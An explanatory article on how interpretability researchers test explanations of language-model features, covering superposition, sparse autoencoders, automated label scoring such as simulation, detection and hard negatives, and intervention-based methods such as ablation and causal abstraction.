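# How to validate explanations of features in language models: the disputes over evidence in mechanistic interpretability

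## What a feature is and what an explanation of it claims

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to explain how a trained neural network produces its output. Developers design a language model's training but not the computation that results, so researchers have to work out afterwards what the parts do. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) divides this work into three steps: splitting the network into parts, describing what each part does, and checking whether the description is true. Most disputes in the field are about the checking. Some researchers accept a description if it predicts when the part is active. Others ask that it predict what happens when someone alters the part, that the part beat simpler tools at a real task, or that the result hold up in comparison with random controls.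 The appropriate test depends on what the description claims, and a short label can make several claims at once.

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer it computes a list of numbers for each token, often several thousand of them. This list is called the activation, and it can be treated as a vector in a space with one dimension for each number. Later layers work only on such vectors, so any information about a passage that affects the output must be somewhere in them. In the loosest sense, a feature is a property that the model represents in these vectors, such as the text being in French or mentioning a dog.

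Early interpretability researchers made the simplest assumption, that each feature has its own neuron, which is one coordinate of the activation in a layer that treats coordinates separately. They shared this assumption with an old doctrine in neuroscience. They found some neurons with one clear meaning, but many others had several. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that is active on academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text, and a well-known neuron in an image classifier responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. An observer can infer little about what the model has detected from the fact that one of them is active.

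### Superposition

The leading account of why this happens is the superposition hypothesis, which *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) set out and demonstrated in small artificial networks. It starts from the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that models represent features as directions in activation space, so that the activation is a sum of feature directions, each scaled by how strongly its feature is present. A space of n dimensions has room for only n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with n. A network can therefore store many more features than it has dimensions if their directions overlap slightly. This overlap causes interference, meaning that when one feature is present, its neighbours look slightly present too. If most features are absent from most texts, neighbours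 rarely occur together and interference does little harm.

Elhage and colleagues trained a network to compress five features of unequal importance into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When all five were usually present, the network represented the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four of them in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. When each was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

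*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an even smaller example of why sparsity makes this workable. Two independent features, f₁ and f₂, each equal 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. The network stores both in a single number, h = f₁ − f₂. A decoder then reads f₁ as the positive part of h and f₂ as the positive part of −h. It errs only when both features are present, which happens with probability p², because they cancel and h is 0. The decoder recovers a share 1 − p/(1 − p) of each feature's variance, or about 99% when each feature appears once in a hundred inputs. A purely linear decoder, which cannot discard the negative part, never recovers more than half, however rare the features are. So a simple linear readout can fail to recover information that a nonlinear readout would recover almost perfectly.

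Polysemantic neurons do not prove that a network uses superposition. Shi and colleagues point out that two features at right angles will both show up in both neurons if their directions lie at 45 degrees to the neuron axes, even though the features do not overlap and nothing is lost. Bricken and colleagues tried to prevent superposition during training by forcing very few neurons to be active at once, but still got polysemantic neurons. They explain this with an example in which a single on-off neuron must help predict the next token in four equally likely, mutually exclusive contexts. If the neuron fires in only one context, the average prediction loss is ¾ ln 3, about 0.8; if it fires in two, the loss is ln 2, about 0.7, so the polysemantic neuron predicts better. How far superposition describes large language models is also unsettled. Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear what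 to generalise from their toy networks to real ones.

### The sparse autoencoder

If a model does store features as overlapping directions, and if only a few are present at a time, then one can try to recover the directions from a large sample of activations. The usual tool is the sparse autoencoder, a small separate network that researchers train on the activations of the model they want to study. It has two halves. The encoder takes an activation vector x and computes a value for each of a large number of units, called latents:

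fᵢ(x) = ReLU(wᵢ · x + bᵢ)

Here wᵢ and bᵢ are learned weights, and ReLU is the function that keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. The decoder gives each latent a direction dᵢ in activation space and adds these directions up, in proportion to the latents' values, on top of a constant vector c:

x̂ = c + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

The result x̂ is the reconstruction, and the full set of directions dᵢ is the dictionary. Training adjusts all the weights to make the following loss small, on average, over many activations:

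L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x) ‖dᵢ‖

The left-hand term is the reconstruction error. The other term is the sparsity penalty, which increases in proportion to the strength of each active latent. The factor ‖dᵢ‖, the length of the latent's direction, stops the autoencoder from lowering the penalty by shrinking every fᵢ and lengthening every dᵢ to match, which would leave the reconstruction unchanged. The constant λ sets the trade-off between accuracy and sparsity. The loss doesn't measure what the latents mean or what the model does with x afterwards. Sparsity is a proxy for interpretability, on the assumption that a description with few parts per token will have parts that people can understand.

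Two numbers summarise the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction in a trained dictionary. L0 is the average number of latents with a value above zero on a token. Explained variance is the share of the variation in the activations that the reconstruction captures. It equals one minus the ratio of the average squared error to the average squared distance of the activations from their mean. The loss penalises the sum of the latents' values instead of L0, because L0 is a count that changes in jumps and so provides no useful gradient for training. This penalty also makes the values of active latents too small. Later designs avoid this problem. TopK autoencoders keep a fixed number of the largest values and zero the rest, while JumpReLU autoencoders learn a threshold for each latent and zero any value below it.

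Bricken and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, brought the method to wide attention in October 2023, at about the same time as an independent group led by Hoagy Cunningham. Bricken's group applied it to a language model with a single layer and 512 neurons. They trained dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 latents on 8 billion activations and closely studied the one with 4,096 latents. It was still unclear whether a similar method would work on a model that people actually used. In May 2024, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues reported in *Scaling Monosemanticity* that they had trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's commercial models. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active per token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance. In the largest dictionary, 65%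 of the latents never fired in a sample of 10 million tokens, which leaves about 12 million that did.

An unexplained third may matter a good deal to the model's performance. Sharkey and colleagues cite a test in which researchers replaced activations in OpenAI's GPT-4 with reconstructions from a dictionary of 16 million latents. The model then predicted text about as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power.

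Claude's weights and activations are private, so outsiders could not rerun the Anthropic work. In August 2024, *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024), from Google DeepMind, released JumpReLU autoencoders for open models. They cover every layer and sub-layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and selected layers of the 27B version (the numbers are billions of parameters). Training such a suite costs more than most academic groups can spend, and the weights are free to download, so Gemma Scope became the common test bed. Most of the disputes in the later sections involve it. Google has since released a successor, Gemma Scope 2, which covers the whole Gemma 3 family, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, according to *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026).

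The Anthropic papers call the units of their dictionaries "features". Sharkey and colleagues prefer to call these learned units "latents", because "feature" already has several meanings. The distinction is worth keeping because a researcher can train a latent and look it up by number without knowing whether the model has a matching feature.

### Where a label comes from

A new latent has a direction and a number but no name. To name it, researchers usually run a large body of text through the model, rank the passages by how strongly they activate the latent, and look for a common theme in the top passages. Templeton and colleagues print examples from the top 20. For latent 31164353 of their largest dictionary, these passages mention the Golden Gate Bridge, and the label follows directly. Other labels take more judgment. They label another latent "transit infrastructure", but two of the passages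 they show for it call a bridge or a tunnel a choke point, so "transport bottlenecks" would fit part of the same evidence. For dictionaries with millions of latents, a language model reads the passages and writes the label. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a different approach, which ignores the input and lists the words that the latent's direction makes more likely in the output.

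The passages that activate a latent most strongly can be unrepresentative of the rest. Bricken and colleagues found a latent for Arabic script and checked it across its whole range of activation. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent is active, which strongly supports the label. However, that share falls from 98% where the latent is highly active to 25% where it is barely active. The choice of texts also matters. Sharkey and colleagues describe an experiment on BERT, an older language model, in which people read very different meanings into the same direction depending on which collection of texts the top passages came from. They conclude that a label is a hypothesis that still needs testing, and complain that the field has often treated such hypotheses as findings. Researchers have since built automatic methods for scoring labels against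 new text.

### Four claims about one latent

Suppose a latent in a dictionary is labelled "baseball" because the passages that activate it most strongly are all about baseball. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a critical survey of 138 studies, distinguishes four things that calling this a success could mean. Recoverability is the claim that the latent matches a feature the model really has. Semantic interpretability is the claim that the label correctly distinguishes passages on which the latent fires, here those about baseball, from passages on which it does not, such as those about cricket. Mechanistic faithfulness is the claim that the unaltered model uses the latent as the explanation describes, for instance to make words like "inning" more likely. Behavioural utility is the claim that the latent helps with some task,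 such as filtering baseball articles out of an archive.

Evidence for one of these four kinds of success may not count towards the others, as some invented but ordinary cases show.

The latent might exactly match a real feature of the model, and that feature might be "games played with a bat and ball". In mostly American text, nearly all the strongest examples would be about baseball, and the labeller would never see the ones about cricket. The label "baseball" would then be wrong even though the latent had recovered the feature correctly. Or the model might have no single baseball feature, only separate ones for pitchers, team names and tables of scores, and the latent might fire whenever any of them is present. "Baseball" would then predict the latent's activity very well, even though the latent matches no single feature of the model.

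Even if both the match and the label are good, the model may not use the feature in the way described. It might predict "inning" from the words just before it, by a route that doesn't involve this direction. Bricken and colleagues acknowledge this risk. An autoencoder is trained only on activations, so its latents could reflect patterns in the training text that have no bearing on what the network does. To test this, they intervened on the Arabic latent. When they fixed it at its highest observed value, the model began to write Arabic script, and when they removed its contribution, predictions of Arabic text got worse. These effects are independent evidence because they were not used to train the dictionary. A later section discusses the harder question of whether such effects also show how the unaltered model works.

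A latent can have utility even if its label is wrong. One that actually responds to hyphenated pairs of digits would be an excellent baseball filter in an archive where only the baseball pages print scores that way. Conversely, a latent with a true label and a real role in the model may be worthless for filtering if a simple classifier trained on a few hundred labelled articles does the job better. Utility also depends on the user's goal. Lamsiyah and colleagues give the example of language identity, the information in an activation about which language a text is in. One group of researchers removes it because it interferes with finding documents with the same meaning across languages, while another strengthens it to make a model answer in a chosen language. Neither result establishes whether the latents involved are the model's own units.

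Shi and colleagues offer a finer scale with six levels. At the lowest, the activation carries some information about the feature, so a decoder given the activation does better than a prediction made without it. At the highest, the explanation correctly predicts how the model's internal state and behaviour would change under alterations that were not used to fit the explanation. The scale also requires the model to behave as before when reconstructions replace its activations, which the fourfold division leaves implicit. None of the six levels concerns the wording of a label. The label is part of the researcher's description, and one could identify a feature perfectly without being able to name it. The four claims are more convenient for discussing the field's disputes, because most of the disputed tests bear on one claim at a time. Lamsiyah and colleagues also grade the evidence within each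 claim. For a label, the evidence is weak if it consists only of selected activating passages, moderate if the label predicts activity on unseen passages with and without the property, and strongest if the label has also survived near misses and counterexamples and distinguishes the latent from similar ones.

### Why nobody has a list of the true features

There is no list of the features that Gemma 2 or Claude really has, partly because people disagree about what should be on it. With one, all of this would be easy to settle, because one could look up "baseball" and compare.

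Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions of a feature. The first, any function of the input, makes "cat plus car" as good a feature as "cat" and allows endless others. The second, any property that people can understand, leaves out whatever a model has discovered that people have not. They leaned towards the third, a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron. They admitted that this was slightly circular, and in practice it doesn't help someone explain one particular network. More than two years later, Sharkey and colleagues still found no satisfying formal definition.

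Even if researchers agreed on what a feature is, activations alone would not determine which features a model has. Suppose that a model adds a vector s to its activation for any text about sport, and a further vector b, of equal length and at right angles to s, when the sport is baseball. Activations are then s + b on baseball texts and s on other sports texts. One dictionary has a latent for s and another for b. A second dictionary has a latent for s and another for the combined direction s + b. Both reconstruct every activation perfectly. On baseball texts, the second dictionary needs only one active latent where the first needs two, and its sparsity penalty is about 1.4 instead of 2 (taking s and b to have length 1). Training will therefore favour the second dictionary, in which the "sport" latent is inactive whenever the sport is baseball. Researchers call this absorption and have documented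 it in real dictionaries. We can tell that the second dictionary is wrong here because the example specifies what the model does, but a researcher who had only the activations would see just its perfect reconstruction and high sparsity.

When researchers build the data themselves, they can check whether an autoencoder recovers the true features. Lamsiyah and colleagues report an experiment with 128 known features, which counted a feature as recovered if some latent pointed closely enough in its direction. A TopK autoencoder recovered 98.4% of them when it kept 20 latents per input, and 23.4% when it kept 50. On a real language model, nobody could have told which setting was better. Tests of labels, interventions and controlled tasks each rule out some candidate dictionaries, but the survey describes them as only partial constraints.

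There may also be no definite list of features to find. Bricken and colleagues leave open whether models are in some fundamental sense made of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact. They report one piece of evidence that models are made of features. A second model, trained from a different random start, yielded an Arabic-script latent whose activity correlated at 0.91 with that of the original. But the match could come from the text both models were trained on, so it does not settle the question.

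The same authors looked for a way to measure how good a dictionary was, but found none satisfactory. They tried total information, but it did not track how interpretable the latents seemed, so they relied on a combination of reading examples, counting how often latents fired, measuring reconstruction error and studying toy models with known answers. Templeton and colleagues, working on a far larger model, still had no gold standard. They used the training loss as a proxy and said they had little confidence it was the best one.

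## The view that an explanation should predict when a feature is active

Some interpretability researchers judge a label such as "baseball" by how well it predicts when the latent is active on text that was not used to write the label. This test can show that a label is wrong, which finding a theme in the twenty passages that activate the latent most cannot do. Language models can run the test on millions of latents. It also requires no theory of how the model being studied computes, since researchers only have to run that model and record when the latent is active.

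*Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023), from OpenAI, introduced the test and applied it to neurons. OpenAI's announcement of the same title gives scale as the main reason. People had until then inspected neurons by hand, which "doesn't scale well" to networks with tens or hundreds of billions of parameters. Anthropic's team met the same limit later that year when studying a one-layer model. They trusted human judgement more than any metric, but their blinded rater rated only 162 latents and neurons, so they added automated scores. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, took up the idea in 2024 with a firmer view of what a label is. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) write that "an interpretation should serve as a binary classifier", meaning that it should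 predict whether the feature is active in a given passage. They also want scores that take little compute, so that they can train better labelling models and spot poor dictionaries.

None of these groups takes a good score as proof of what a unit does. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that is active on full stops. It might signal that the next word needs a capital letter, or it might be counting sentences. The label "full stops" predicts its activity equally well in both cases.

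### Simulation scoring

The method of Bills and colleagues is called simulation. Researchers run the model over a large body of text and record one neuron's activation at every token. GPT-4 receives some of the passages with the highest activations, together with the values, and writes a short label. A language model then receives the label and some new passages, without the values, and predicts the activation at each token. The score is the Pearson correlation between the predictions sₜ and the real activations aₜ:

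r = Σₜ (sₜ − s̄)(aₜ − ā) / √( Σₜ (sₜ − s̄)² · Σₜ (aₜ − ā)² )

Here s̄ and ā are the averages over all tokens. The score is 1 if the predictions rise and fall in exact proportion to the activations, and near 0 if the two are unrelated. Scale doesn't matter, so a simulator that predicts half the true activation on every token still scores 1.

The samples were small because every token needs its own prediction. *autointerp finds sparse coding beats alternatives*, a LessWrong post, applied the method to an early sparse-coding dictionary. GPT-4 wrote each label from five 64-token fragments, and GPT-3.5 then simulated the latent on ten more, five chosen from those with the strongest activations and five chosen at random. The score on such a test mostly reflects whether the label separates very strong activity from none. Anthropic's one-layer study instead sampled the whole range of activations,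 because a neuron with several meanings can appear to have only one in its strongest examples.

OpenAI released labels and scores for all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL. More than 1,000 neurons, about one in 300, had labels that scored at least 0.8, but the vast majority of labels scored poorly. Even the high scores somewhat overstated how good the labels were. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested the labels of the 0.6% of neurons with the best scores and found a precision of 0.64, meaning that about a third of the activity the labels predicted did not occur.

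The low scores may be due to the neurons as much as to GPT-4, since no short label fits a polysemantic neuron. Templeton and colleagues later found support for this when they used simulation to compare 100 random latents from their smallest dictionary with 100 random neurons of Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, the latents scored significantly higher.

### Detection and fuzzing

Paulo and colleagues criticized simulation for two reasons besides its price. First, a latent is inactive almost everywhere, so most of the variation in its activity is whether it is active at all, and predicting its exact strength adds little. Second, researchers usually ran simulation on passages where the latent was active, which hardly tests whether the label excludes passages where it is inactive. EleutherAI's blog post on the project illustrates the problem with a latent that is active on the word "stop" after "don't"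 or "won't". The label "the word stop" covers every passage where the latent is active but also many where it isn't, so it has high recall and low precision. The label "stop after don't" has high precision but misses the cases with "won't".

Detection scoring tests for both errors. For each latent, Paulo and colleagues collect 100 passages on which it is active, ten from each tenth of its activation range, and 100 on which it is inactive. A scorer model receives the label and five shuffled passages at a time, and marks each passage 1 if it fits the label or 0 if it doesn't. The score is the share of right answers. Because the two groups are the same size, this equals the average of the scorer's accuracy on active and inactive passages. In a variant called fuzzing, either the active tokens in a passage or other tokens are marked, and the scorer judges whether the marked tokens fit the label.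 EleutherAI put the cost of labelling and scoring 1.5 million latents of GPT-2 at about $1,300 with an open model, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods.

On a dictionary of 131,000 latents for Gemma 2 9B, the median label scored 0.74 on detection and 0.76 on fuzzing. Labels assigned at random scored 0.51, close to the 0.50 expected from guessing. The scores also agree fairly well with human ratings. When people rated how well 81 labels fitted their passages, the rank correlation was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection.

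Disagreement between the two tests can show what is wrong with a label. The label "Verbs that link a subject to additional information", given to a latent in layer 8, scored 0.90 on fuzzing but only 0.43 on detection. The scorer could recognise "is" in "This is needed" as the right kind of word, but it could not use the label to tell which passages activated the latent, because nearly every English passage contains such a verb.

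The choice of examples for the labelling model also affects how well a label scores, and no choice is best for every latent. Given only the passages that activated one latent most strongly, the labeller described it as the concept of a buffer, and this label scored 0.74 on detection. When the examples came from the whole activation range, the label also covered "buff" and the television character Buffy, and the score rose to 0.93. For another latent, the strongest passages gave a label about food and leftovers that scored 0.89, while the wider sample gave a vague label about prepositions and articles that scored 0.54.

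### Anthropic's specificity rubric

Templeton and colleagues wanted to show that when a latent is active, "the relevant concept is reliably present in the context". They call this specificity. Claude 3 Opus read about 1,000 activating passages for each of four hand-picked latents and graded how well the label fitted:

- 0: the label is irrelevant to the whole passage.
- 1: it is related to the passage, but only vaguely or not near the active tokens.
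- 2: it is loosely related to the active tokens, or related to the text near them.
- 3: it cleanly identifies the active tokens.

Passages with strong activations all fitted their labels well, and the grades fell as the activations weakened. Claude grades only passages in which the latent is active, so the rubric covers only half of what detection covers. It doesn't penalize a broad label for also fitting passages in which the latent is inactive.

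*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a reader's response on LessWrong, used the same grades to challenge the label "Golden Gate Bridge". It estimated from the published graph that under 10% of activations were strong enough to deserve the label, and noted that Claude's grade at the median activation was "irrelevant". Templeton and colleagues had already argued that the strongest activations have the most effect on the model's behaviour, and that setting weak ones to zero improves specificity with little loss in reconstruction. That is a fair defence for someone who wants to steer the model by turning the latent far up, but a weaker one for someone who wants to use the latent as an alarm. The LessWrong response gives the example of a rule that shuts a system down whenever the "code error" latent fires, which sound code would trigger constantly. The simplest repair is to include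 a threshold in the label, so that the latent is said to mean "Golden Gate Bridge" only above a certain value.

### Methods and scores since 2025

Most methods still infer a label from the passages that activate the latent, though some newer ones let an agent propose a label, test it and revise it. Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SAEVerbalizer*, do not use these passages. They train the later layers of a language model to turn latents' directions into labels, then add a latent's direction to the model's activations while it processes a fixed prompt. Their best version, built on a 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model, agreed with the existing labels for 56% of a broad sample of well-labelled latents. On a 1-billion-parameter model, agreement was as low as 4% in one layer. The team notes that agreement does not make a label correct, because the existing labels are guesses from activating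 passages, so labels from this method still need testing on text.

The best recent scores look much higher than EleutherAI's median of 0.74. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) studied 2,061 latents from a million-latent Gemma Scope dictionary for Gemma 2 2B, and 1,347 of them scored 0.9 or more on a standard automated test. However, the study started with 10,000 latents and excluded those that fired too rarely or did not fire on shortened versions of their own examples. The tests also differ. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) attributes most of the variation in automated interpretability scores to choices in the pipeline. Its own version of simulation uses one number per passage instead of one per token. Its detection score is the chance that an active passage ranks above an inactive one, whereas Paulo and colleagues use the share of right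 answers. Comparing two scores is unwise unless the same pipeline produced both.

### Balanced tests and rare latents

Even with a sound pipeline, a high detection score can mislead, because detection tests use similar numbers of active and inactive passages, while ordinary text contains far more inactive ones. If a judge using the label correctly classifies 90% of active passages and 90% of inactive ones, it scores 0.90 on a balanced test. But if the latent is active in one passage in 1,000, then in 100,000 passages of ordinary text the same judge correctly flags 90 of the 100 active passages and wrongly flags 9,990 of the 99,900 inactive ones. Only 90 of its 10,080 flags, or 0.9%, are correct.

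More generally, if π is the share of passages on which the latent is active, a the accuracy on active passages and b the accuracy on inactive ones, then

precision = aπ / (aπ + (1 − b)(1 − π))

With π and a as before, b must rise to about 99.91% for half of the flags to be correct, which gives a balanced score of 0.9495. For 90% of the flags to be correct, b must be about 99.99%, which gives a score of 0.9499. The score therefore differs by only 0.0004 between a label whose flags are wrong half the time and one whose flags are wrong a tenth of the time. A test with 100 inactive passages could not detect this difference, because at either error rate it would usually contain no false alarms.

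The figure of one in 1,000 is not extreme, since Paulo and colleagues report that most latents are active in less than 0.1% of the text in their sample. Balanced scores are reasonable for comparing two ways of writing labels. But anyone who wants to use a label to search an archive or monitor a model needs to know its precision in ordinary text, which the balanced score doesn't measure.

### Over-broad labels and hard negatives

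The inactive passages in a detection test are usually random, which makes them easy to tell from active ones. Suppose the word "stop" occurs in one passage in 500, and "don't" or "won't" comes before it in half of those. EleutherAI's latent is then active in one passage in 1,000. The over-broad label "the word stop" fits every active passage, and a random inactive passage has only about one chance in 1,000 of containing the word. The label therefore scores almost 1.00 on a balanced test, although the latent is inactive in half the passages the label picks out in ordinary text.

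Researchers noticed over-broad labels from the start, and the OpenAI study credits Leo Gao as the first to do so. To catch such labels, Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025), in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, test them on hard negatives, which are sentences that closely resemble the active ones but don't activate the latent. In the example above, every hard negative would contain "stop", so the label would wrongly accept them all and its score would drop to 0.50. Ma and colleagues report that their test exposes biases in existing methods. They also split each label into components and refine it step by step in a branching search, so that a latent with two meanings can have a label with two parts. EleutherAI tried using passages that activate other latents with similar directions as hard negatives.

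Hard negatives make the score depend on how similar the chosen sentences are, and the score no longer estimates how often the label would be wrong in ordinary text. The scorer must also be able to distinguish hard negatives from text that activates the feature. In EleutherAI's early tests on GPT-2, the scorer mostly failed to detect when fuzzing had marked the wrong tokens, even though the wrong tokens were chosen at random.

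Testing a label on new sentences from the same collection of text will not reveal a mistake that the collection itself causes, as in the 2021 BERT experiment described in the previous section. If a neuron responds to something broad, and a dataset contains only one kind of example of it, a label that describes only that kind will still predict the neuron's activity very well on unseen passages from that dataset. The label therefore needs to be scored on text of a different kind. OpenAI warned that the high-scoring explanations from Bills and colleagues could do very poorly on text unlike the text used to produce them. Paulo and colleagues tried two collections for Gemma 2 9B and got median detection scores of 0.74 and 0.76. This is reassuring about the general level of the scores, but a stricter check would be to write each label from one collection and test it on the other.

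### One label for many latents

A label can pass all these tests and still fail to pick out its latent, because other latents fit it equally well. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, examined 722 latents from Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 70M that experts had labelled by hand for an earlier project. There were only 235 different labels among them. Some 82% of the latents shared a label with at least one other, and "plural nouns" applied to 101. McCann measures the loss in bits. If nₐ of the N latents have label a, then the label tells a reader

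I = log₂ N − Σₐ (nₐ/N) log₂ nₐ

bits about which latent it belongs to. Identifying one latent among 722 takes 9.50 bits, and the labels supply 6.65. The missing 2.85 bits are equivalent to a choice among about seven equally likely latents.

Detection scoring misses this because it gives two latents the same score if they are active on the same test passages and have the same label. McCann proposes discrimination scoring to fix the problem. For each latent, a researcher finds the other latents whose activity overlaps with it most, then draws pairs of passages in which the first activates only the latent being tested and the second activates only its neighbour. A judge then chooses which passage fits the label better. The label "plural nouns" would score about 0.5, or chance, against another plural-noun latent. McCann has not yet run the method, which would take about 32 times as much compute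 as detection scoring with eight neighbours and four pairs for each.

The 82% probably overstates the problem for a typical dictionary. McCann acknowledges that the experts labelled many Gemma latents from one conceptual region, and grammatical number dominates the list of repeated labels. Many of the repeats also come from different layers. A model may well represent plurality at several layers, in which case the same label is true of each latent and the layer distinguishes them. The problem is more serious within a layer. In some of their notes, the experts add that a "plural nouns" latent is active in algebra or in scientific writing, which the short label omits.

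### Latents that stay silent on matching text

The opposite failure occurs when a latent is inactive on text that fits its label. Templeton and colleagues said they had trouble measuring this because it is hard to generate text about a concept without bias. Instead, they did a basic check and found that the Golden Gate Bridge latent was active on the opening sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages. The cause of such a failure can also be unclear. If a "baseball" latent is inactive on a baseball report, it may be unreliable, or it may reliably respond to something narrower than baseball.

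Tian and colleagues avoid the ambiguity by leaving out the label. They give a language model 15 passages that activate a latent and have it write ten similar ones. The latent's sensitivity is the share of the new passages that also activate it. Most latents had high sensitivity, but of the 1,347 with interpretability scores of at least 0.9, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, including 23 at 0.2 or less. To check that the new passages were similar to the originals, people compared 62 that had failed to activate their latent with the original examples, without knowing which passages were which. They judged 79% indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83% of passages that did activate the latent. About 6% of well-labelled latents therefore fail to activate on at least half of the text that should activate them. The true share could be higher, since the filtering may have favoured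 simple latents.

One known cause is absorption, in which a general latent fails to activate because a more specific one activates instead. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, found another in TopK autoencoders, which keep only the k strongest latents for each input. They paraphrased sentences and checked which latents of a GPT-2 dictionary stayed active. Among rare latents (those active on 0.5% to 5% of inputs), the share that stayed active after a paraphrase fell from 0.645 to 0.497 as k rose from 32 to 128, even though reconstruction improved. With a larger k, more latents sit just above the cutoff, where a small change in wording is enough to move them below it. Of the latents closest to the cutoff, 94% dropped out after a paraphrase, compared with 0.6% of those furthest from it. Some of these losses may be legitimate, because a latent that tracks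 a particular word should stop activating when that word changes.

Tian and colleagues found lower average sensitivity in wider dictionaries, while Huang and colleagues found that width made almost no difference once they held k fixed. The widths they tested barely overlap, however. Huang and colleagues compared dictionaries of 3,072 to 12,288 latents, and the Gemma Scope dictionaries that Tian and colleagues studied had between 65,000 and a million. To improve sensitivity, Huang and colleagues add a term to the training loss that keeps a sentence's active latents ranked above their closest competitors when the wording changes. This raised the sensitivity of rare latents by 8.8 percentage points on new sentences, with little change in reconstruction.

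## The view that an explanation should predict the effect of changing a feature

A label can predict perfectly when a latent is active even if no later layer of the model responds to that latent. More text would only confirm the label, but changing the latent would show that it has no effect. Changing a unit can also help decide between two descriptions that predict the same activity, such as the two accounts of OpenAI's full-stop neuron. If a researcher switches that neuron on in mid-sentence and the next word starts with a capital, the result supports the capital-letter account over the sentence-counting one. Ordinary text could not provide this evidence.

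Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, measured how closely a latent's importance for detecting a concept matches its effect on the model. They trained classifiers to read the sentiment of film reviews from the latents of a GPT-2 Small dictionary, and used standard attribution methods to score how much each latent contributed to a classifier's prediction. They then changed 116 latents one at a time and recorded how much the model's own preference for "wonderful" over "awful" moved. Across all the reviews, the rank correlation between a latent's importance to the classifier and its effect on the model was at most 0.28. Three attribution methods agreed with each other much better, at 0.42 to 0.80, so their agreement was poor evidence about what the model uses. Noise may explain some of the low correlation between importance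 and effect, because the word preference is a rough measure of sentiment. It moved in the expected direction only 77% of the time when the researchers deleted a sentence's sentiment word, and 70% of the time when they added a clause with a clear sentiment.

Several groups therefore treat intervention as the standard. Atticus Geiger, Christopher Potts and colleagues developed a formal theory of it in *Causal Abstraction* (2023). Marks, Rager and colleagues applied the standard to autoencoder latents in *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024). In *RAVEL* (2024), Huang, Wu and colleagues ask that an explanation describe the causal effects of a model's parts, hold on new inputs and isolate one concept from others.

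### Ablation, clamping and interchange

Ablation removes a unit's contribution to test whether the model needs the unit for some behaviour. Researchers set the unit either to zero or to its average over a dataset. Zero is a natural choice for a latent, which is inactive on most text, but it may be an unusual value for a neuron and disrupt the model for unrelated reasons. Using the average preserves the information that is common to the whole dataset. If every sentence in the dataset needs a verb next, setting a unit to its average removes its information about whether a particular subject is singular or plural, but keeps its information that a verb is due.

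Clamping fixes a unit at a chosen value, often a high one, to test whether the unit can cause an effect. The Arabic-script latent of Bricken and colleagues passed this test. However, the unit may never take that value on such a text without intervention, so the model's response may be weak evidence of how it ordinarily processes the text.

An interchange intervention copies a unit's value from one run of the model into another. The researcher runs the model on a base text and on a second text that differs in a known way, then repeats the base run with the unit fixed at its value from the second. This tests what information the unit carries as well as whether it matters. If a unit encodes whether the subject is singular or plural, then copying its value from "The parent" into a run on "The parents" should change the model's next word from "are" to "is". Huang and colleagues favour this kind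 of intervention because most others set a unit to values that no input would produce. The copied value is always one that the model has computed, although its combination with the rest of the base run may still be unnatural.

### Causal abstraction

Interchange interventions can test a whole hypothesis about how a model solves a task. *Causal Abstraction in Model Interpretability* (2024), a short survey, credits Geiger and colleagues with first applying this idea to AI models. The researcher writes the hypothesis as a small algorithm with named variables, specifies which units of the model correspond to each variable, and then makes the same change in the algorithm and the model. If the algorithm describes the model correctly, both should give the same output.

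The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) introduced in *MIB*, includes a simple case. The hypothesis is that a language model adds two-digit numbers as children do at school, with a variable that records whether to carry a one. The base problem is 17 + 25, where the ones digits add up to more than ten and the carry is 1. The second problem is 30 + 47, where the carry is 0. Copying the carry from the second problem into the first makes the algorithm answer 32 instead of 42. If certain units of the language model hold the carry, then copying their values should make the model answer 32 too. Over N pairs of a base text b and a second text s, the score is

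accuracy = (1/N) Σ [ A(b, X ← X(s)) = M(b, F ← F(s)) ]

Here A is the algorithm, X is its variable, M is the model, and F is the set of matching units. The bracket equals 1 if the two outputs are the same and 0 otherwise. In a distributed interchange intervention, F can be any set of directions, not just neurons, because the researcher rotates the activation into new coordinates, copies some of them, and rotates back.

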